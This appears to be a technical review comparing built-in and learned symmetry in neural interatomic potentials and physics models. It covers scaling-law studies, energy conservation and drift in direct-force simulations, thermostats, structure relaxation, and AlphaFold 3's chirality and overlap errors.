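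The clearest benefit appeared when Hebbar and colleagues trained on lower-momentum sprays and tested on higher-momentum ones. The plain network's accuracy fell rapidly beyond the training range, while the penalised networks lost less accuracy. At a setting that kept 30% of the real top quarks, the penalised networks rejected 10 to 20 times as much background as the plain one. Hebbar and colleagues did not compare the penalty with data augmentation, which might have given a similar improvement. The penalty also doesn't limit the violation for any particular input.

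### The cost of augmentation

The usual way to teach a network rotation symmetry is to rotate each training example at random. In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) worked out how quickly this reduces the symmetry error, which they define as the average distance between a model and its average over all rotations. For models made of polynomials, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of random rotations per example, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rotations.

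Well-chosen rotations can remove the error completely. Suppose a model of objects on a circle wrongly depends on their orientation, and this dependence is a sum of waves that repeat one, two or three times per turn. These waves average to zero over the four quarter turns, so fitting the model to all four rotated copies of the data makes it exactly invariant. A wave that repeats four times per turn is unchanged by a quarter turn, so removing it as well takes five equally spaced copies.

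In three dimensions the numbers grow much faster. Klintebäck and colleagues list sets of 43 rotations for polynomials of degree 4, 960 for degree 14 and 207,576 for degree 51. They also prove that the number must grow at least as fast as the cube of the degree. This kind of augmentation gives a real guarantee, but only for polynomial models fitted by least squares. They say that the extension to deep networks is not obvious. (Ortner discloses that he is a partner in a firm that licenses force fields.)

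How much symmetry a model needs depends on what people use it for. Small symmetry errors can matter because rotation symmetry keeps angular momentum constant. When Klintebäck and colleagues simulated three particles on a ring with a slightly asymmetric energy, the total angular momentum soon drifted. In chaotic systems, such errors can grow exponentially. But if the task is only to find a stable arrangement of atoms, a small error in the forces moves the answer by a proportionally small distance, whether or not the model is symmetric.

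The same paper includes a standard result that favours plain models. Averaged over all orientations, a model's symmetry error cannot exceed its total error, because rotational averaging is a projection, as explained earlier. If a model's energies are typically wrong by 5 units, its symmetry error is at most 5 units, and making the model more accurate lowers this limit.

### Measuring the symmetry a network has learned

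In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how far below that limit a real network stays. They studied PET, a transformer for atoms that has no built-in rotation symmetry and learns it from randomly rotated examples. They rotated an input in many ways, turned each output back to the original orientation and calculated the standard deviation of the results, which is zero for an exactly equivariant model.

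The median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10% for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces. Elesedy and Zaidi's result implies that removing all asymmetry lowers the squared error by the square of the symmetry error. If the ratios held for errors averaged over all orientations, the total error would fall by only about 0.5% for energies and 5% for forces. Exact symmetry would therefore improve PET's accuracy only slightly, although it could still matter in a long simulation.

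Domina and colleagues also split the output of each layer of the network into parts that change in different ways under rotation. One part stays the same, as an energy does. Another turns, as a force does, and higher-order parts have finer angular patterns. PET began with almost only the simplest parts, which suggested that it would have trouble with properties that need the finer ones.

They tested this on a component of molecules' electron density with an angular order of 8. After 2,000 passes through the data, PET had learned nothing and was outputting values close to zero. Its symmetry error had fallen because an output of zero is perfectly symmetric. A low symmetry error therefore doesn't show that a model is useful unless the model is also accurate.

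Domina and colleagues fixed this by changing only PET's input, leaving the rest of the network unconstrained. PET normally receives the distance and direction of each neighbouring atom. They replaced these with spherical harmonics, standard functions that describe finer angular patterns. With patterns up to order 2 the network still failed, but with patterns up to order 4 or 8 it learned the task. They describe this approach in their abstract as "guaranteeing physical fidelity", but the outputs are still only approximately symmetric.

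### Correcting a trained model

Engineers can reduce the remaining asymmetry without retraining the whole network. Domina and colleagues refitted only PET's last layer with a penalty on the symmetry error, a step that takes one pass through the training data. Most outputs improved only modestly, because random rotations had already removed most of the asymmetry. For stress (the internal forces that squeeze or stretch a material), the refit could halve the symmetry error while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

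A more general correction averages the model's answers over rotated copies of the input, as described earlier for quarter turns. Software can use only a finite set of the possible rotations in space, so a small error usually remains. Averaging over 24 rotations also takes 24 times as much computation.

Simulations of moving atoms can use a version that needs less computation. Bigi and colleagues recommend applying a new random rotation at each time step, which adds almost none. The model's errors then point in varying directions and partly cancel. If the errors were fully independent, those from 10,000 steps would add up to about 100 times a single error, compared with 10,000 times if they all pointed the same way. The random rotations prevent systematic drift but don't make any individual step symmetric.

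Some corrections do guarantee that a physical constraint holds exactly. The forces that a direct-force model predicts for an isolated molecule may not add up to zero, which would make the molecule accelerate by itself. Subtracting the average force from the force on each atom makes the total exactly zero.

### Direct forces with occasional gradients

Averaging over rotations can't make forces conservative, because conservation depends on how the forces vary between neighbouring arrangements of the atoms. Computing the forces as the gradient of a learned energy does make them conservative, but it makes predictions two to three times slower and training about three times slower. In 2025, Bigi and colleagues proposed two ways to use the gradient and still get most of the speed of predicting forces directly.

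A network can be trained in stages. It first learns to output forces directly, which is faster, and then trains for a shorter time on forces computed from the gradient of an energy. For example, suppose a pass through the data takes one hour with direct forces and three hours with gradients. A hundred passes with gradients take 300 hours, while 90 direct passes followed by 10 with gradients take 120. In tests on liquid water, training in stages reached the accuracy of ordinary gradient training in much less time. The finished model computes its forces from an energy, so they are conservative for every input, even though the early training used direct forces.

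The other method, multiple time-stepping, saves time during the simulation. It needs a network that can produce both kinds of force. Most steps use only the direct forces. At every eighth step, the software also computes the gradient and corrects for the difference between the two forces, multiplied by eight to cover the whole interval. In the example of the ball on the table, the direct force pushes the ball slightly sideways at every step, and the correction pushes it eight times as hard in the opposite direction. If a full circle takes 800 steps, the ball moves only 3.6 degrees around the circle between corrections, so the pushes almost cancel.

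If a gradient evaluation takes F times as long as a direct one, and the software needs it only every M steps, the average cost per step is

1 + (F − 1)/M

times that of a direct-force simulation. With F = 2 and M = 8, that is 1.125. Bigi and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 20%, still far less than the cost of using gradients throughout.

In the water simulations, the results were essentially indistinguishable from those with gradient forces at every step, whereas direct forces alone made the water heat up rapidly. This agreement is an empirical result and isn't guaranteed, because the forces between corrections are still not conservative. Correcting every eight steps works for water but could be too infrequent for a system whose direct forces are less accurate or change more quickly. Users can monitor the difference between the direct and gradient forces and correct more often if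 it grows.

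## Does the advantage of built-in symmetry last as data and compute grow?

A network without built-in symmetry, such as PET, has to spend part of its training learning to be symmetric. An equivariant network doesn't, but each of its training steps usually takes more computation. Which of them is the better choice at large scale depends on how fast the error falls as engineers add computing power. It often follows a power law,

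loss = F / C^γ,

where C is the training compute, F is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. Researchers usually count C in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

If built-in symmetry halves the multiplier F and leaves the exponent γ unchanged, the equivariant network has half the loss at every compute budget. If symmetry also raises γ, the lead grows with compute. Sutton's argument implies that a plain network starts out worse but has the larger exponent, so it eventually overtakes the equivariant one. The three main studies disagree. One found a roughly constant lead for the equivariant network, another found a growing lead, and the third matched the best equivariant models with a very large plain one.

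### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues trained transformers to predict how three to ten rigid objects move as they fall and collide. They simulated 400,000 scenes with a physics engine. The network receives the objects' surfaces, as triangle meshes, at two moments and predicts where they will be at the next. Simulation provides almost unlimited data, and the task is exactly symmetric when the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, is shifted, rotated or reflected.

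They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has these symmetries built in but otherwise follows the standard design closely. Both networks ignore the order of the triangles, and both move each object as a rigid whole. Training many sizes of each network, with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, gave these formulas for the lowest loss at each budget:

plain: 1.03 / C^0.268
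equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

Dividing the first formula by the second gives 7.36 / C^0.032. The plain network's loss is therefore about 2.3 times the equivariant network's at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹. The plain network would need about nine times as much compute to match the equivariant network's loss at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The ratio falls slowly and would reach 1 near 10²⁷ FLOPs if the formulas continued to hold. That is 100 million times the largest budget in the experiments, and the prediction depends on a difference of only 0.032 between the exponents. If the real difference were half as large and the ratio in the middle of the tested range stayed at 2, the ratio would reach 1 at about 10³⁶ FLOPs instead. The 95% confidence intervals for the exponents are 0.213 to 0.284 for the plain network and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one. With this much overlap, the exponents could be equal,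 in which case the ratio would never reach 1, or the equivariant network could have the larger exponent. The safest conclusion is that the equivariant network leads by about a factor of two across the tested range, with no reliable trend.

In another experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct training data. When data was scarce, the plain transformer fell far behind the equivariant one. Data augmentation closed this gap if training repeated the same examples thousands of times. But when there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead, so the plain transformer still needed more compute to match it.

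As compute grows, the two networks also need different balances of size and training data. According to the fitted formulas, with ten times the compute, the plain network should be about twice as large and train on five times as much data. The equivariant network should be about 4.8 times as large and train on 2.1 times as much data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant network can represent free fall with very few parameters but needs many more to handle collisions precisely. Comparing the two networks at the same size and with the same amount of data would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

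### Molecules

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much larger effect in interatomic potentials. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million electrically neutral molecules, showing each network every molecule once, and measured the combined error in energy and forces on other molecules. All four networks predicted forces directly.

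The unconstrained network receives the distance and direction of each neighbouring atom as ordinary numbers. EGNN also carries vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC works from distances and angles among groups of up to four atoms, which don't change when the molecule rotates. eSEN carries more detailed angular patterns, similar to the spherical harmonics that Domina and colleagues gave to PET. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

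| Network | Largest version, parameters | Compute exponent γ | Tenfold compute divides the loss by | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 79 million | 0.142 | 1.4 | 132 times |
| EGNN | 63 million | 0.173 | 1.5 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 8.3 million | 0.255 | 1.8 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 3.7 million | 0.403 | 2.5 | 5.6 times |

Here the confidence intervals are narrow and do not overlap. With each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio of the unconstrained network's loss to eSEN's grows by a factor of about 1.8. The gap between these two also remained on a more varied set of 4 million molecules that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

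Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that engineers should not leave a model to learn symmetry on its own, especially at large scale. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have built-in rotation symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The exponent for EGNN, the simplest of the symmetric networks, is only 0.031 higher than that of the unconstrained network. Most of the improvement comes from how much geometric detail the layers can represent. Raising the angular detail within eSEN from order 2 to order 4 also increased its exponent.

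Existing theory would not predict such a large change in the exponent from symmetry alone. A molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotation symmetry removes three of them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that such a small reduction in dimension can't easily explain the change, and they leave the explanation to future work.

Another weakness is that the study enlarged each network only until it filled the memory of one graphics processor, a limit eSEN reached at 3.7 million parameters. eSEN's steep curve therefore comes from small models and may flatten in larger ones.

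### Penalties, repeated data and averaging

If the steeper curve came from symmetric outputs, methods that encourage symmetry without enforcing it should also help. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested this by adding a symmetry penalty to the unconstrained network's loss, which trained it to also predict the correct energy and forces for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network used data slightly more efficiently, with a larger data exponent, but its parameter exponent fell and its compute exponent did not change.

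Processing six versions of each molecule also takes six times as much computation. At an exponent of 0.142, a sixfold increase in compute would divide the loss by about 1.29, so with the same compute the penalised network has a loss about 29% higher. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not test performance outside the training range, where Hebbar and colleagues' penalty for particle physics did improve results. They also tried only one simple penalty in full, because training was unstable with an alternative based on very small rotations.

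To test the effect of repeated data, they then trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. The unconstrained network began to overfit without augmentation, and its power law broke down. Augmenting the data with random rotations restored its exponent to about 0.14, as if every molecule were new. eSEN kept its exponent, so its lead still grew.

Averaging the trained network's predictions over rotated copies of the input also reduced the error only slightly. The benefit had levelled off by about 32 rotations, and the exponent for the number of parameters stayed the same. This fits Domina and colleagues' finding that asymmetry accounts for only a small part of PET's error. Since making the final output symmetric captures so little of the advantage of equivariant layers, most of that advantage must come from their intermediate computations.

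A toy experiment supports this distinction. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compares a network trained on rotated copies of the data with an equivariant one that averages its output over all rotations in a finite set. With this augmentation alone, the first network failed on tasks that the second could solve. When the first network also averaged its predictions at test time, the two matched exactly in all 245 paired runs that finished. According to the paper, this match does not extend to networks whose internal layers are equivariant, such as Cohen and Welling's. Those networks restrict every intermediate step, which averaging the output can't reproduce.

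### A very large model without rotation symmetry

Bigi and colleagues instead built the best plain model they could. They enlarged PET to 730 million parameters and trained it on databases of more than 100 million crystal structures. For the first ten passes through the largest database, the model predicted forces directly. For the next five, it computed them from a learned energy, and training ended with one pass through a combined dataset. The finished model therefore conserves energy by construction, but it learned rotation symmetry from augmented data.

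Matbench Discovery is a public benchmark in which a model has to find the stable materials among about 257,000 hypothetical crystals. PET's F1 score on it was 0.924, and eSEN's was 0.925. The F1 score combines the share of a model's "stable" predictions that are right with the share of stable crystals that it finds. The table gives three further measures. The conductivity error is the error in predicting how well a crystal conducts heat. Heat conduction depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy, so this error tests whether the model's energy surface is smooth. The geometry error measures how far the predicted atomic positions are from those in quantum-mechanical calculations. Averaging is over rotated copies of the crystal.

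| Model | Accuracy | Conductivity error | Geometry error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, energy-based forces, averaged | 0.977 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| PET, energy-based forces, not averaged | 0.975 | 0.119 | 0.070 |
| PET, direct forces, averaged | 0.976 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| PET, direct forces, not averaged | 0.973 | 0.216 | 0.099 |
| eSEN | 0.977 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| NequIP | 0.971 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

PET clearly beats eSEN on conductivity, but its lead over NequIP is small. Rotational averaging improves the geometry but makes no difference to conductivity in the energy-based version. The conductivity results also depend on how the test is run. To estimate how stiffly an atom is held in place, software moves it slightly and records how the forces change. Bigi and colleagues moved each atom in both directions and took the difference in forces, which cancels some of the errors caused by broken symmetry.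 Using both directions can more than halve the conductivity error for non-equivariant models. Tests of equivariant models usually move each atom in only one direction.

The results for molecules depend on size. Bigi and colleagues trained PET models with 14 million and 190 million parameters on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules, short protein fragments and water. They used energy-based forces throughout. The table shows the average force error in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

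| Test set | Small eSEN | Small PET | Large eSEN | Large PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubChem molecules | 6.10 | 6.79 | 4.21 | 3.53 |
| Single small molecules | 1.85 | 2.23 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of small molecules | 2.77 | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| Dipeptides | 3.04 | 3.58 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| Amino acids in water | 5.76 | 8.78 | 3.68 | 4.37 |
| Water | 3.88 | 6.11 | 2.50 | 3.05 |
| QMugs drug-like molecules | 5.70 | 6.71 | 3.78 | 2.91 |

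The small PET has larger force errors than the small eSEN on six of the seven sets. The large PET has smaller force errors than the large eSEN on five, but larger ones on water and on amino acids in water, which matter a great deal for biological simulations. The large PET also has the lowest energy error on all seven. PET improved more with size than eSEN did on every set, which is the opposite of what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents suggest. But two sizes of each model are too few to establish a trend, and the two models' increases in size were not matched.

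Bigi and colleagues also timed the SPICE models on systems of several sizes, and describe PET as an excellent compromise between accuracy and speed. They measured PET themselves but took eSEN's times from its developers' paper, which used the same type of processor. They expect that better software could still change the comparison in either direction. PET runs faster than its parameter count suggests. A structure typically has 30 to 50 times as many pairs of neighbouring atoms as atoms, so giving the network more numbers per atom adds many parameters but almost no running time.

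On a broader benchmark, LAMBench, an earlier version of the large model had mixed results. It predicted resistance to shearing better than any other model listed, but GRACE, an equivariant model, predicted resistance to compression better. Its worst result was on reactions at catalyst surfaces, where its average error in reaction energy was 4.2 electronvolts, the largest of the 16 models. The best model's error was 0.23. Bigi and colleagues think that a few extreme failures inflated the average, and point out that the training data contained no explicit examples of surfaces. A PET model whose training did include surfaces had an error of 0.33. (LAMBench's reference calculations use different settings from the training data, so they treat the scores as a rough guide only.)

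### What could reconcile the three studies

The plain networks in these studies differ greatly. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's network, each message between atoms depends on only two atoms, and an atom averages the messages it receives. PET runs a transformer over all of an atom's neighbours, so a single layer can compute the angles between their directions. GemNet-OC's good results suggest that easy access to angles matters a lot. Some of the gap that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found may therefore come from a weak plain network rather than the missing symmetry.

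Their own attempt with a standard transformer failed, with the loss levelling off early in training. But they gave that network raw coordinates and let every atom attend to every other, so it also lacked translation symmetry and any preference for nearby atoms. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that transformers efficiently learn invariance to transformations that preserve angles, including rotations. It notes that AlphaFold 3 and similar systems, which gave up built-in equivariance, apply transformers to scientific tasks with only a limited set of possible symmetries, including these.

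A fairer test keeps the architecture fixed. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) does this with a network that describes each atom's surroundings relative to a set of axes. The network is equivariant if the axes turn with the surroundings, but has to learn the symmetry by augmentation if all atoms share one randomly chosen set of axes. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, the equivariant version's error fell faster with more data, which agrees with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. With little data, however, the augmented version was sometimes more accurate, even though built-in symmetry is usually expected to help most when data is scarce.

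The studies also differ in how long they trained their models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main results and Brehmer and colleagues' compute results come from a single pass through the data. Bigi and colleagues trained PET for 300 passes through SPICE, three times as many as eSEN's developers reported, and say that unconstrained models need more passes to converge. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's 100-pass run doesn't test this claim because it used only 1% of the molecules, so it involved no more training than one pass through all of them.

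Bigi and colleagues also did not match the training budgets. They estimate that PET and eSEN took about the same compute on SPICE, but they inferred this from prediction speeds because eSEN's training times were not available. Their results show how accurate a plain model can become, whereas the other two studies measure how much compute is needed to reach a given accuracy. A plain model could learn less per FLOP and still top a benchmark after enough training.

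Fewer FLOPs also don't guarantee shorter training. Brehmer and colleagues saw tenfold differences in training time between networks with equal FLOPs, so the equivariant network's ninefold saving in compute at the largest budget could disappear when measured in time. However, when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours on identical processors as well as FLOPs, the more structured networks still had the steeper scaling curves.

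Such timings can change quickly. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) sped up training of NequIP and Allegro, a related equivariant network, by 5 to 10 times, mostly by improving the software for their central operations. Training on more than 100 million structures now takes about 100 to 750 processor-hours. Their largest NequIP model has 32 million parameters, less than a twentieth of PET's 730 million. Its conductivity error is 0.129, close to PET's 0.119, and the two models have the same geometry error. These results weaken the argument that equivariant models are too slow to train at scale, although Kavanagh and colleagues did not train a plain network for comparison.

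The studies also left out different symmetries. Brehmer and colleagues' plain transformer had to learn the effects of both shifting and rotating a scene. PET and the unconstrained network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh use only relative positions, so they did not have to learn shifts, which are harder to learn than rotations. Part of the twofold gap in the collision experiments may therefore come from having to learn shifts, and almost nobody proposes removing shift symmetry from interatomic potentials.

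PET's results support learning rotation symmetry from data, but not learning energy conservation that way. In the Matbench Discovery table, removing rotational averaging from the energy-based version of PET doesn't change its conductivity error. When PET predicts forces directly, the error rises from 0.119 to 0.197, even with the averaging. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks all predicted forces directly, so their exponents don't measure the value of conservation.

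### When the data sets the limit

Scaling exponents also depend on which structures are in the training data. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained an invariant potential (M3GNet), an equivariant one (MACE) and PET on between 10,000 and 1.16 million structures, chosen in ten ways, such as at random or by balancing the chemical elements. For each architecture, the data exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on the selection method.

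The choice of data could even reverse a ranking. MACE normally had a lower error than M3GNet, but it did worse with 10,000 structures chosen to balance their chemistry. Keane and colleagues warn against assuming that equivariant models always have the advantage on small datasets. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained all their networks on the same molecules, so the choice of data can't by itself explain the differences they found. But because that choice can affect results, it is unsafe to compare their exponents with those from another dataset or to assume that the same differences would appear there.

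At the largest scale, better data may matter more than either kind of architecture. Kavanagh and colleagues found that the conductivity error kept following a power law as they increased the training set from 10.5 million to 113 million structures, but the error in predicting which materials are stable fell much less than expected. NequIP's errors were largest for compounds of metals such as vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron, averaging about 27 to 48 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, compared with 19.7 over all materials. One likely cause is that the quantum-mechanical calculations in the training data include a correction for some compounds of these metals but not others, an inconsistency that would also affect a plain network trained on them.

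## Do learned models of molecules obey the laws they were not given?

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly score predictions one at a time. A molecular simulation uses thousands or millions of predictions in a row, so small violations of a physical law can add up. Interatomic potentials that predict forces directly show how much this matters. AlphaFold 3 and similar models allow a different test, because they predict atomic positions without a built-in rule against two atoms occupying the same space.

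### Measuring how far forces are from conservative

As explained earlier, forces are conservative if the table of their rates of change, the Jacobian, is symmetric. In 2025, Bigi and colleagues turned this condition into a measure. Any Jacobian J is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The measure is the size of the antisymmetric part relative to the whole,

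λ = ‖J_anti‖ / ‖J‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Conservative forces have a λ of 0, and forces with no conservative part have a λ of 1. For the earlier ball on a table, whose force was wrong by 1%, λ is about 0.01.

On a few structures of liquid water, λ was 0.004 for a direct-force version of PET and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose potential. It was 0.017 for Equiformer and 0.032 for SOAP-BPNN, an older and less accurate type of network. Equiformer has rotation symmetry built in and its λ was still above zero, so this symmetry alone doesn't make forces conservative.

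These values are small overall, but λ grows with the distance between atoms. Bigi and colleagues calculated λ separately for each pair of atoms and found that the asymmetry shrinks with distance more slowly than the interaction does. The two are similar in size by about 6 ångströms, and λ approaches 1 for still more distant pairs. The violation is therefore largest, in relative terms, for slow processes in which many molecules move together.

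### Why a low test error can hide the problem

People use direct-force models because they are typically two to three times faster. On 64 water molecules, PET took 8.6 milliseconds per step with direct forces and 19.4 milliseconds with forces computed from an energy. The average force error was 24.8 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström with direct forces and 19.4 with energy-based ones. A user might reasonably accept a 28% larger error for more than twice the speed.

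But, as the ball on the table showed, average force error doesn't show whether a model's mistakes add up over time. It also gives little weight to slow motions. At a given temperature, every vibration has the same average potential energy, but its mean squared force grows with the square of its frequency, so a motion ten times slower contributes only a hundredth as much. In the water data, the forces within molecules were about four times as large as the net forces on whole molecules. A model that gets the stiff bonds right can score well even if it handles the slow rearrangements of the liquid badly, and chemists often want to study those rearrangements.

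A more direct test is to move atoms around a closed path and add up the work. Bigi and colleagues rotated and deformed one water molecule inside the liquid, then returned it to its starting position. With energy-based forces, the total work was zero to within the computer's precision. With direct forces, it was 132 thousandths of an electronvolt for PET, −241 for Equiformer and −410 for SOAP-BPNN, compared with a typical thermal energy of about 26 at room temperature. ORB's total was only 15, yet ORB heated simulated water about ten times as fast as PET did. The result from a single path can therefore be misleading, and Bigi and colleagues call the choice of path arbitrary.

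### Energy drift in simulations

To test the effect of the violation, they simulated water that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. With conservative forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value of about 300 kelvin. With PET's direct forces, the water heated up at about 7 trillion degrees per second.

That rate sounds absurd because the simulated times are so short. It amounts to 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). If each step covers a thousandth of a picosecond, the water gains 0.007 degrees per step, which is too little to look wrong. But a one-nanosecond simulation takes a million such steps, and at a constant rate the water would gain 7,000 degrees.

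ORB was at a disadvantage in this test because its developers had not trained it on the water data. However, ORB and Equiformer also gained energy in simulations of graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium, while two energy-based models stayed stable. The energy drift depends only loosely on λ. ORB and Equiformer have almost the same λ, but Equiformer heated the water about as slowly as PET did. Equiformer also took more than 1.5 seconds per step, which is too slow for most simulations.

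Software can force the total energy to stay constant by rescaling all the velocities after each step. When Bigi and colleagues also tried this, the simulation no longer ran away, but the energy was wrongly distributed among the atoms. Different elements settled at different average kinetic energies, whereas in a real liquid at equilibrium, hydrogen and oxygen atoms have the same average kinetic energy.

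### Controlling the temperature

Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold a chosen temperature. A local thermostat acts on each atom separately, through friction and small random kicks. A global thermostat speeds up or slows down all the atoms together, which disturbs their motion less. The table shows average temperatures in kelvin for water that should stay at 300. The times in femtoseconds (thousandths of a picosecond) show how quickly each thermostat acts, with shorter times meaning stronger control.

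| Model | Local, 1,000 fs | Local, 100 fs | Local, 10 fs | Global, 10 fs | Hydrogen only, global | Oxygen only, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET, energy-based | 300.3 | 300.1 | 300.1 | 300.1 | 299.6 | 301.0 |
| PET, direct | 312.8 | 301.4 | 300.1 | 300.3 | 295.6 | 309.9 |
| ORB, direct | 351.0 | 304.2 | 300.4 | 301.0 | 336.2 | 229.5 |
| SOAP-BPNN, energy-based | 300.5 | 299.8 | 299.9 | 300.1 | 298.9 | 302.4 |
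| SOAP-BPNN, direct | 1,200,000 | 340.7 | 301.9 | 309.7 | 265.5 | 399.5 |

The strongest local thermostat brings every model close to 300 kelvin. But its random kicks make the molecules diffuse about five times more slowly, so the simulation has to run about five times as long to explore the same arrangements. This more than cancels the speed gained from predicting forces directly.

The global thermostat keeps the molecules moving at a more natural rate and gets the average temperature nearly right, but ORB's hydrogen atoms end up more than 100 degrees hotter than its oxygen atoms. A user who checked only the average would see 301 kelvin and miss this. Multiple time-stepping, the method described earlier that corrects PET's direct forces every eight steps, keeps both elements within about 0.1 degrees of the target.

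Bigi and colleagues also tried a more elaborate thermostat that damps fast vibrations but barely affects slow motions. Earlier researchers had used the same settings to control numerical errors in simulated water. With direct forces, the water heated up to 524 kelvin in PET's simulation and 1,182 kelvin in ORB's. This heating fits the measurements of λ for separate pairs of atoms, because the slow collective motions that this thermostat barely damps are also the least conservative.

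They expect these problems to shrink as models improve. The forces in the training data are conservative, so a model that predicts them more accurately must also come closer to conserving energy. PET's direct forces, for example, caused much milder problems than SOAP-BPNN's.

### Finding stable structures

Chemists also use forces to find stable structures. Software moves the atoms along the forces until the largest force falls below a threshold. If the forces are not conservative, the atoms can go around a loop and never settle. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached a very strict threshold within 1,000 steps.

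| Model | Single water molecules | Liquid water | Small organic molecules | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SevenNet, energy-based | 81 | 88 | 92 | 97 |
| MACE, energy-based | 94 | 83 | 94 | 99 |
| ORB, direct | 69 | 9 | 1 | 76 |
| PET, energy-based | 83 | 58 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PET, direct | 75 | 52 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SOAP-BPNN, energy-based | 91 | 59 | Not tested | Not tested |
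| SOAP-BPNN, direct | 79 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

ORB's poor results may have other causes besides non-conservation, since its architecture and training data differ from those of SevenNet and MACE. Numerical precision also matters, as ORB's success rate on crystals was only 10% at its default settings, which round numbers more coarsely. The two versions of PET make a fairer comparison, and the difference between them is small. The threshold was also much stricter than many users need. In water, PET and ORB usually reached a reasonable structure with direct forces, although the remaining forces kept fluctuating.

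In 2026, Bigi and colleagues ran a much larger test with a threshold at least 500 times looser. They used the large PET model to relax 256,963 crystal structures, moving the atoms and the edges of the repeating cell until the forces were small. They then checked whether each crystal had kept its original symmetry. PET is not guaranteed to preserve it, whereas a model with exact rotation symmetry does so automatically because the forces it predicts on a symmetric crystal share the crystal's symmetry.

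With a tolerance of 0.01 ångströms from the atoms' ideal positions, 70% of the final structures kept their symmetry under energy-based forces, compared with 16% under direct forces. With a tolerance of 0.1 ångströms, the figures were 88% and 81%. Most of the distortions caused by direct forces were therefore tiny, between 0.01 and 0.1 ångströms.

Averaging the direct forces over rotated and reflected copies of each crystal raised the 16% to 77%. This averaging can't make the forces conservative, so most of the loss at the strict tolerance must come from imperfect rotation symmetry. Domina and colleagues found that asymmetry made up a larger share of PET's error for direct forces than for energies, which supports this conclusion.

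Losing symmetry can be an advantage when searching for stable materials. Titanium has a body-centred cubic structure that is stable only at high temperatures. In a calculation at zero temperature it is unstable, but an exactly symmetric model predicts zero force on the atoms, so they never move. PET's slight asymmetry pushes them out of this arrangement, and they settle into a different, locally stable one. But automated software often uses a crystal's symmetry to choose how to analyse it, and a distortion of 0.02 ångströms could lead it to choose the wrong procedure. Bigi and colleagues recommend looser tolerances or rotational averaging.

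Vibrations are more sensitive than structures because they depend on how the forces change as atoms move. Directly predicted forces often gave significantly different vibration frequencies, even after software made the Jacobian symmetric and removed any net force. Bigi and colleagues consider an energy-based model safer for calculating vibrations. They also report that direct-force models often do worse in applications than energy-based models with equal or larger test errors.

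### Overlapping atoms and wrong handedness in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which predicts the shape of a protein together with that of its ligand, the molecule attached to it. Its training includes no penalties for impossible structures, so the network must learn from examples that atoms don't overlap and that a molecule keeps its handedness.

A molecule is chiral, or handed, if it differs from its mirror image. For example, four different groups can attach to a carbon atom in two arrangements that mirror each other like left and right hands. The two forms can behave very differently in the body because the binding sites of proteins are also handed.

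Abramson and colleagues reported that the model's predictions sometimes break each rule. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand structures, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness, although its input includes a reference structure with the correct one. It also sometimes places atoms on top of each other, and in the worst cases whole protein chains overlap. Penalising overlaps when choosing between predictions removed many of these cases, and almost all that remained were in very large complexes of protein with DNA or RNA.

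The 4.4% is more troubling than it looks because it is the rate after filtering. For each structure, the team generated 25 predictions and divided a prediction's score by 100 if its ligand had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. A flawed prediction could therefore rank first only if practically all 25 were flawed. If flaws occurred independently across predictions, each prediction would need an 88% chance of being flawed to produce a 4.4% rate. More likely, the model gets a few molecules wrong almost every time, and generating more predictions for those molecules would not help much.

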